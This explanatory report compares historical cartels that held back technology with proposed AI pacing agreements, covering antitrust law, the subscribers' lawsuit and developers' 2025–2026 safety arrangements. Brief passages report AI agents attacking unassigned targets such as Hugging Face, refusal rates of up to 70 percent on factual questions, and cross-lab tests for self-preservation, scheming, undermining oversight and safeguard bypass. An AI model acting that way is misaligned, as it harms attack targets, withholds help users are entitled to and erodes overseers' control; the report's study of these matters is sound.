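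### German carmakers and cleaner diesel exhaust

Four decades later, German carmakers held back a technology they had already developed. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, from a separate tank. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular technical meetings known as the "circles of five". The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates their illegal conduct from June 2009 to October 2014.

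The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. The Commission, quoted by DieselNet, explained that this removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required.

A limit on tank size can limit how much pollution a car removes. If a 20-liter tank has to last 20,000 kilometers, the car can use only one liter per 1,000 kilometers. A carmaker that wanted to use 1.5 liters to remove more pollution would need a 30-liter tank or have to ask customers to refill after about 13,300 kilometers. Rivals could check the tank size and refill interval by examining a car and its manual, so the companies had little need for inspections.

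The carmakers argued that they had wanted to make refilling convenient for customers. This may have been one of their aims, since drivers benefit from a common refilling system. But companies can agree on a standard for nozzles and filling stations without sharing their plans for AdBlue consumption. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, said the decision was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*).

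The Commission began its investigation in 2017, about three years after the conduct ended. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, its formal charges in 2019 were broader than the final decision, also covering particle filters for petrol cars and going back to 2006 for the AdBlue system. All the companies settled in 2021. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel, and the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of about €875 million.

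This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no agreement on prices or dividing up customers. BMW called the case uncharted territory for antitrust law and said the Commission had calculated the fine as it would for an ordinary cartel, with a reduction because the case was new (CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*). Companies that agree to hold back technology today would find it harder to claim they did not know it could be illegal.

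### Truck makers and the timing of new technology

The European truck makers' cartel agreed on both technology and prices. Senior managers of six companies first met in Brussels in January 1997, and later at trade fairs and other events. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, staff at the companies' German subsidiaries ran the cartel from 2004, mostly by email. The members made about 90 percent of Europe's medium and heavy trucks.

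The truck makers coordinated their factory list prices, when they would introduce technology to meet new European emission standards, and how they would pass the cost on to customers. Because the standards had legal deadlines, an agreement on timing could delay cleaner trucks only until those deadlines. It would mainly have stopped a company from attracting buyers by selling a cleaner truck early.

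Sources disagree on how much the cartel's coordination on technology mattered. The campaign group Transport & Environment, in *Truckmakers fined record €2.93bn for running 14-year cartel on emissions technology*, says that the companies delayed cleaner technology. The Commission's finding, as reported by EUbusiness, was narrower. It said that the companies coordinated the timing of launches but had not aimed to avoid or manipulate compliance with the standards. Coordination could even bring some launches forward, although companies that want to keep costs down have little reason to agree to that.

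The cartel lasted until the Commission carried out surprise inspections in 2011. Five of the companies settled in 2016, and the Commission fined the sixth, Scania, a year later, bringing total fines to €3.8 billion. In *Truckmakers may still gain from cartel*, Transport & Environment argues that this was modest for the size of the market. With typical sales of 350,000 trucks a year over 14 years, it comes to roughly €780 per truck. The fines covered prices as well as timing, so they don't show how large the fine for an agreement on timing alone would have been.

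### The light-bulb cartel's limit on bulb life

The Phoebus cartel had the strictest enforcement of any of these cases. The world's leading light-bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed it in 1924. By 1925 it had limited the life of a household bulb to 1,000 hours, down from the usual 1,500 to 2,000. Every factory had to send samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and pay a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard. Members also paid fines for exceeding their sales quotas.

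The cartel's enforcement shortened bulb life, but slowly. EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History* reports that the average life of a standard bulb from members' factories fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34. Customers therefore needed about 49 percent more bulbs for the same hours of light. Even after eight years of tests and fines, the average bulb still lasted a fifth longer than the limit. The Second World War ended the cartel.

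IEEE Spectrum's *The Story Behind the Story Behind the Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* recounts how the historian Markus Krajewski studied the lightbulb cartel through Osram's company records in a Berlin archive. He concluded that its members wanted to sell more bulbs, though they claimed to be offering brighter and more efficient bulbs in exchange for a shorter life.

This trade-off is real, because a hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. Suppose a 60-watt bulb lasts 1,000 hours, and a bulb that lasts 2,000 hours needs 10 percent more electricity to give the same light. Over 2,000 hours, the long-lived bulb uses 12 more kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.20 at 10 cents each. If both types sell for the same price, and that price is below $1.20, buying two short-lived bulbs costs the customer less overall.

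The UK's Monopolies Commission later accepted an argument of this kind. It found no evidence against the manufacturers' view that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and dismissed the charge of planned obsolescence as "misconceived" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*). The fines for bulbs that burned out too soon also fit this explanation. However, a standard that is reasonable for most customers does not justify punishing a factory that makes a longer-lasting bulb for the rest, such as those with hard-to-reach lamps. Both accounts may be partly right, since a limit can suit many buyers and still be profitable for the companies that set it.

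### Why these agreements could last

All four agreements lasted for years, if the government was right about the American carmakers. In models of research races, such agreements are fragile because members can cheat secretly, but members of these four could watch one another's products, launch dates or announcements rather than research alone.

| Agreement | Duration | What members could check | What ended it |
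|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | 1953–1969, as alleged | Announcements and shared technical reports | Lawsuit and settlement |
| German carmakers | 2009–2014 | Tank sizes and refill distances | Ended before the investigation |
| Truck makers | 1997–2011 | List prices and launch dates | Surprise inspections |
| Phoebus | 1924 to the Second World War | Laboratory tests of sample bulbs | War |

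A carmaker could secretly develop a better device, but it could not earn anything from it until it sold cars containing it, and by then its rivals would know. An AI developer can benefit from a secret advance sooner, for example by using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. An agreement on release dates would be about as easy to check as the truck makers' launch dates, but limits on capability research inside a company would be much harder to check.

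Carmakers also had less reason to cheat than bulb makers. Customers had limited reason to pay more for cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker that broke the agreement could not expect to win many of them. A longer-lasting bulb is easier to sell, which may be why Phoebus needed a testing laboratory and fines. AI customers readily pay for more capable models, so a pacing agreement would probably need enforcement at least as strict as that of Phoebus. Its inspectors would also have to measure something less obvious than the life of a bulb.

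These cases prove that rivals can hold technology back together for years, but they do not show how often such agreements succeed. Historians and competition authorities know about them because someone kept records, reported a partner or raided an office. An agreement that collapses after a few months leaves less evidence, and one that nobody discovers leaves no public record. Suppose that rivals make 100 such agreements, that 80 quickly collapse, and that authorities discover only five, all of them among the 20 that last. An observer would see five lasting agreements and none of the 80 failures.

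The sample also overrepresents harmful agreements. Competition authorities look for agreements that hurt the public, so they are unlikely to publish a long decision about one that did some good.

### Withholding a benefit and preventing a harm

The American carmakers allegedly agreed to delay pollution controls, which would have protected other people from their cars, while competing hard to sell the cars. Real observed in 1973 that this competition, together with the enormous use of the combustion engine, had produced the smog. Supporters of a pacing agreement want AI developers to hold back the product itself, because they think it could be dangerous. An equivalent agreement among carmakers would have been to sell fewer polluting cars until the controls were ready.

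Whether an agreement to hold technology back harms or benefits the public can depend on how the technology affects people outside the market. In the earlier duopoly example with low leakage, the research cartel's cut of about 2.09 units costs buyers and firms about $5.15. If each unit would have brought people outside the market $4 of benefit, as cleaner exhaust does, the total loss rises to about $13.50. If each unit would instead have done them $4 of harm, the agreement leaves the public about $3.20 better off.

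The case for holding a technology back then depends on whether the harm is real, and the companies' own word is weak evidence of that. In three of the four cases, the companies gave reasons that sounded good for the public or customers. The American carmakers said they were cooperating to solve a health problem, the German carmakers spoke of convenient refilling, and the bulb makers spoke of quality. AI developers would need to let people with no stake in their profits examine the evidence of danger.

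The smog case is more relevant as a warning about shared safety work than about pacing. Developers who pooled their safety research could also agree that none of them would announce or adopt a new safeguard until all were ready. They might have the same motive as the carmakers, since a safeguard that works at one company gives regulators a reason to require it of every company. Developers might also agree, as in the German case, to do no more than a legal safety standard requires.

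The 1982 judgment in the smog case suggests a way to reduce this risk. Developers could share safety research and agree on a minimum level of protection, while each remained free to do more, to do it sooner and to speak to regulators separately. A pacing agreement would cap capability research, and it would need careful wording to avoid delaying safeguards as well. The wording would be hardest for findings that improve both safety and capability, because a developer could present a forbidden advance as a safety measure, or its rivals could block real safety work by claiming that it broke the agreement.

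## How competition law treats joint research and agreed slowdowns

The 1982 judgment in the smog case let carmakers do research together but barred them from agreeing to delay using the results. Similar rules apply to companies in general under American and European competition law. Sharing safety work is mostly lawful under both, but an agreement on the pace of development could be illegal. Since September 2026, AI developers, some of their customers and officials have been arguing about whether the law should change.

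### Two tests in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But courts condemn a few types of agreement without considering any justification. These agreements, which lawyers call illegal per se, include price fixing and usually agreements between rivals to limit output. Customers who win either type of case can collect treble damages, which are three times their losses.

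The test a court applies often decides the case, and it can depend on how the companies set up their agreement. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement among developers to slow capability research with a joint investment in safety research in which each developer sets its own timetable. A court could treat the first as a limit on output. Developers might reply that less research does not mean less output, since in Gan's model the computing power they take from capability research goes to customers. The smog case ended without a ruling on the alleged conspiracy, so it does not settle the question.

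Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would accept the argument that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry, but allows that they might be more lenient toward AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale.

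Those people are also why this precedent matters so much for a slowdown. In the earlier duopoly example, the harm that a research cartel prevented could exceed the losses it caused buyers and firms. An economist would count both, but an American court would count the loss to buyers and might leave out the harm prevented.

### Restrictions that a joint project needs

A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful as part of a larger project. William Howard Taft, then a judge, gave an example in an 1898 case about a cartel of pipe makers. Someone who sells a shop may promise not to open another one nearby, because otherwise the buyer might lose the shop's customers. The promise restricts competition, but it makes the sale possible. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. It has to serve a legitimate arrangement and be reasonably necessary for it. A restraint whose only purpose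 is to limit competition is called a naked restraint.

Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* applies the distinction to chemical companies. In a product swap, one company sells a competitor's product, which can keep customers supplied but may require the companies to agree on some terms of sale. But when several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, coordinated their negotiations with sellers to push down the price, the European Commission treated this as a naked cartel and in 2020 fined them a total of €260 million.

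Suppose two AI developers write a set of secret test questions together. They can agree not to train their models on the questions, because the test would be useless for a model that had seen the answers. A further agreement that neither will release a new model for six months is not ancillary, since the test works just as well without it. An agreement to release only models that pass is harder to classify. Developers could argue that the test achieves little if they ignore the results, but each could decide independently to respect them.

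A pacing agreement is particularly hard to defend under this doctrine because the slowdown is usually the whole agreement. Adding a small joint laboratory would not help unless the slowdown were necessary for the laboratory to work.

### What the American law on joint research protects

Congress gave joint research extra protection in a 1984 law, now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Röller and colleagues and Sovinsky studied ventures registered under this law. The law requires courts to judge joint ventures under the rule of reason, considering competition in research as well as in products. It also limits damages against ventures that notify the government.

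To qualify for the limit on damages, the members must notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing an agreement, stating who they are and what they plan to do. The government then has 30 days to publish a notice. The members don't need the government's approval, and it can still sue them. If a court found that a venture cost its customers $50 million, the members would normally owe $150 million, but they would owe only $50 million plus interest if the notification covered their conduct. In either case, they would pay the customers' legal costs.

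The Act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. But Congress excluded eight types of conduct from the definition. Several concern ordinary business, such as dividing up markets, limiting production outside the venture, or exchanging price information that the project doesn't need. The exclusion that matters most for AI covers agreements that restrict the members' "other research and development activities". The only exception is for limits that are reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's results or a member's confidential information.

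The Act thus protects research joint ventures, in which rivals pool their findings, but not research cartels, in which they agree on how much research each will do in its own laboratory. A research cartel is not automatically illegal, but it is subject to the ordinary antitrust tests and to treble damages if it fails them.

The exclusion also applies to agreements that require members to do other research, which could cause problems for shared safety work. Requiring each developer to do a minimum amount of safety work would reduce free riding, but the Act would not cover that requirement if the work were done outside the venture. It also would not cover a duty to share findings that a developer made outside the venture. Developers could probably avoid both problems by making the safety work part of the venture, with a joint budget and assigned tasks.

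One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that developers could handle safety through an organization that sets technical standards. Since 2004 the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has also protected such organizations if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A private committee of the largest developers would probably not qualify. Even if an organization did qualify, the protection would not cover the companies taking part, so developers that adopted a limit on research through it could still face treble damages.

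### How the European rules differ

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty is its main rule on agreements between companies, and it lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The Sherman Act has no such list. The European Commission applied Article 101 when it fined the German carmakers over their diesel exhaust systems.

If an agreement's purpose is to restrict competition, the Commission does not have to prove that it had harmful effects. But the companies can still defend the agreement, unlike in an American per se case. They have to prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

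A regulation in force since July 2023 spares many research agreements this burden of proof. It exempts them automatically if they meet certain conditions, including these:

- All members must have full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use.
- Members that compete with each other can have a combined market share of at most 25 percent when they sign the agreement.
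- The agreement must not fix prices for outside customers, and it can limit output or sales only in a few permitted cases.
- Members must stay free to do their own research in unrelated fields and, once the joint work ends, in the same field.

The last condition allows members of a joint project to promise not to do separate research on the same subject while the project is under way. The American law usually doesn't protect such a promise. But the first condition requires members to share the results, so a research cartel whose members keep their findings private does not qualify.

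An agreement between companies above the 25 percent market-share limit may still be legal, but the companies have to judge that for themselves. The leading AI developers would probably exceed the limit if the relevant market were general-purpose AI models.

European law may also be somewhat more open to arguments about harm to the public. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission accepts that a sustainability agreement can be justified partly by benefits to wider society, as long as buyers in the affected market are among those who benefit. AI customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. It is uncertain whether the Commission would extend this reasoning to an AI slowdown.

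### A shared test suite and a cap on training compute

Suppose four leading developers build a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks. All four can use the tests and see the findings, and each decides alone what to do if its model fails.

In the United States, this project fits the legal definition of a joint venture, so the developers could notify the government of it to limit the damages they could owe. They could also cite a 2014 policy statement in which the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes work by law firms, the statement is a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models, but not for discussing release dates or the pace of research.

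The main danger is that test results could reveal more than the developers need to share. If a developer submits an unreleased model, its rivals might learn how capable the model is and when it will be ready. An independent organization could run the tests and pass on only the findings about dangers. To avoid the restriction in the smog case, the developers would also have to leave each company free to announce or adopt a new safeguard before the others.

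Now suppose the same four developers agree to cap the computing power each uses to train a model. Each keeps its findings private, so they have no joint project that needs the cap.

| | Shared test suite | Common cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| **American law on joint research** | Protected by the rule of reason, with reduced damages after notification | Not protected, because it limits the members' own research |
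| **Ancillary restraints** | Can include a ban on training models on the test questions | No joint project that needs the cap |
| **Sherman Act** | Probably lawful if developers share only what the tests require | May be illegal per se, and a safety defense might fail even under the rule of reason |
| **EU research exemption** | Applies if the developers meet the conditions, including the 25 percent limit | Does not apply, because the developers share no results |
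| **Article 101** | Probably lawful if each developer makes its own decisions about release | Limits technical development, so the developers would have to prove all four parts of the defense |

The hardest part of the European defense would probably be proving that the cap is indispensable. The developers would need evidence that separate decisions, shared testing or a looser limit would not make AI safe enough. The race models support the argument that separate decisions are not enough, but they do not show how strict the cap must be.

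Some proposals fall between the two examples. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause might be illegal per se. Developers could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one developer's failed test would still stop its rivals' work on similar models.

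He also notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as inspections and penalties, help prove that the companies have an agreement. Since the race models suggest that a slowdown needs fast detection of cheating, American law is hardest on the pacing agreements most likely to last.

### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies used to have more official advice on working with competitors. Under guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. In a field of five capable developers, at most two could therefore work together with some confidence that the agencies would not object. This protection did not apply to agreements that were illegal per se.

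The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as under way. Most of the experts in the Chamber's November article opposed an exemption for AI developers, but many of them said guidance would be useful.

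### Amodei's request and the officials' replies

Dario Amodei raised the antitrust problem in a September 12, 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. He suggested that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation.

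It is unclear how narrow the waiver would be. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare evidence of danger, but Holland & Knight notes that Amodei also suggested coordinating limits on training compute. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

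Current and former officials were mostly skeptical. Mondaq quotes four of them:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from new competitors.
- Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or untested products and have no exemption for AI.
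- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

Woodward's offer might not outlast his time in charge. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top competition official also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

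Kanter's argument works well for the shared test suite but not for a cap on training compute. A developer can make its own model safer without its rivals' help, but slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a common limit would, at least in Gan's model.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, has a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

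The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual because it is public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the supportive replies from Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. The Supreme Court took much the same position in the engineers' case in 1978.

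The plaintiffs' first difficulty is identifying what the companies agreed to do. Agreeing that AI development should be slower is different from promising to slow it down. According to Levine, the complaint describes Altman as committing OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. That step, letting independent evaluators work inside the company, doesn't require coordination with competitors, as Holland & Knight point out. The weeks of joint work could be stronger evidence, but only if the companies discussed their pace and not just safety findings.

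The plaintiffs also have to prove that they lost money, although subscription prices did not rise. They argue that subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so they overpay if those improvements come more slowly. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and treble damages would be $720 million. But a court would first need to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and the plaintiffs concede that any effect has not yet appeared in the products.

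Stan reports that the plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If the court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason to keep their legal doubts private, which would make it harder for officials to clarify the rules.

None of the companies had responded to the complaint by October 3. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled its first case conference for December 23. If a judge dismisses the case because the companies never reached an agreement, the decision will not settle whether a real cap would be legal.

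### Who would benefit from a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a defined type of conduct in advance. Felstead argues for a narrow one because legal uncertainty can deter useful cooperation even when the companies would win in court. They might first face years of litigation, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to. His argument is strongest for a pause, since he thinks developers' lawyers may have good reason to advise against one under current law.

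Agency guidance would be quicker than legislation but would offer less protection. The agencies can promise only how they will enforce the law, though courts may find their reasoning persuasive, according to Mondaq. So guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Congress would have to change the law to protect developers from private suits over a pacing agreement.

Others think developers already have enough room to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed project. Some experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefer agency guidance to legislation because it is easier to correct. One of them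 warned that industries have often used safety to excuse standards that restricted competition.

The economic models give some support to the warning about moats. Since a research cartel can be profitable whether or not the research is dangerous, developers could want an exemption even if the danger were small. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. But a pacing agreement would not always protect the leading developers. If a cap affected only the largest training runs, smaller developers could keep improving their models and catch up. The leaders would gain more from a rule that required every developer to run expensive tests, or one that let the leaders decide who could exceed the cap.

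A safe harbor could reduce this risk if it were open to every developer, expired after a fixed period and excluded any agreement on prices or customers. People with no stake in the companies' profits could set the cap, since developers acting together might choose the most profitable pace.

Congress could also set the limits itself. Felstead notes that obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so a legal duty to stop at certain capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem. Developers could campaign for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies from jointly lobbying for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

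## What AI developers have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the leading AI developers had agreed to share some safety findings and to have their safety controls audited. No publicly known agreement among them limited the speed of capability research.

### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

The longest-running arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

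This is a research joint venture in which members keep their research efforts separate. The forum has not announced a penalty for a member that withholds a finding. Reports of dangerous capabilities are the most sensitive of the three kinds, since rivals can also learn from them how strong a model is. Elon Musk's company xAI was not a member when the others signed, though the signatories would have reason to warn it of shared dangers.

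OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions over a user's, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts or schemed.

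The exercise gave each company findings that its own tests had not. On one set of factual questions, for example, OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The two companies used different tests, so their work was complementary.

The companies in the joint evaluation also shared results without promising to do more safety work or less capability research afterward. They tested only released models, which paying customers could already examine, although each company relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Testing released models limited the commercial harm because it revealed little about future products, but it also meant that a warning could come only after the public was using the model.

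### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave a group of companies access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The first partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

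Some of these partners compete with Anthropic in AI, but the program is only partly a joint venture. The partners agreed to share lessons about securing software, but Anthropic did not give them the methods it used to build the model. Anthropic decided on its own to restrict access.

Project Glasswing did not limit research effort either. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one, so restricting a release can reduce misuse without slowing capability research.

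### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was the first detailed proposal for a slowdown by the head of a leading developer. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

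Amodei does not want developers to stop training models. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. He thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
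2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step would be a pacing agreement among developers. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The first step doesn't involve sharing results or agreeing on research effort, though it could make a later limit easier to check. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

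### What the other companies accepted

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

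A binding agreement on speed would need a limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations, and these replies contain none of them. Altman made a specific promise, but it concerned evaluators. Musk made no promise, and he later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding releases would not slow the race to develop those capabilities internally.

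The joint safety work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported in September and cited in the subscribers' lawsuit, is harder to classify. It is unclear from the public statements whether the companies shared only safety findings or also discussed how fast to develop new models.

Governments responded less warmly to the idea of a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on the essay, reports that President Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The United States and China did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which shares information about danger but does not limit research.

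Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun the first step, working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Checks on a pacing agreement could meet the same resistance.

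Amodei expects companies to copy one another's good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. Altman's promise to match the practice of admitting evaluators fits this account. But admitting evaluators does not put a company behind its competitors, whereas slowing its research might. OpenAI's willingness to match the practice is therefore weak evidence that it would slow its research if another company did.

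### A two-week wait at one company

In the November essay, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of AI development in general. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer and that Anthropic has delayed its next model.

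The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations of models. Six waits would then add at most 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic could continue research with older models during each wait.

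Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If one of three racing developers took 84 days longer and its rivals did not, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. If all three did, it would fall to about 69 percent. Even the larger reduction is modest, but the delay may have some value as a trial. The rule is simple and covers the use of one model, so evaluators inside the company could learn how easy compliance is to check before anyone relies on a stricter limit.

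### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just a future technology.

According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

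- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
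- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law later might make sense. But the accord sets no penalties and is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

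The accord is a loose agreement on safety effort. It names tasks that every signatory should carry out, which could reduce free riding, but it doesn't say how much a company should spend on them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. A company could therefore meet its commitments with a much less demanding audit than its rivals use. The regular meetings may also lead to shared results, but they could produce the problem in the smog case if the companies came to treat a common standard as the most that any of them should do.

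The accord does not limit the speed of research. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each developer still improves its chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving earlier. Audits could lower the danger by leading developers to do more safety work, though developers in the model would race faster in response. The table compares larger safety budgets with limits on the share of each developer's computing power used for capability research.

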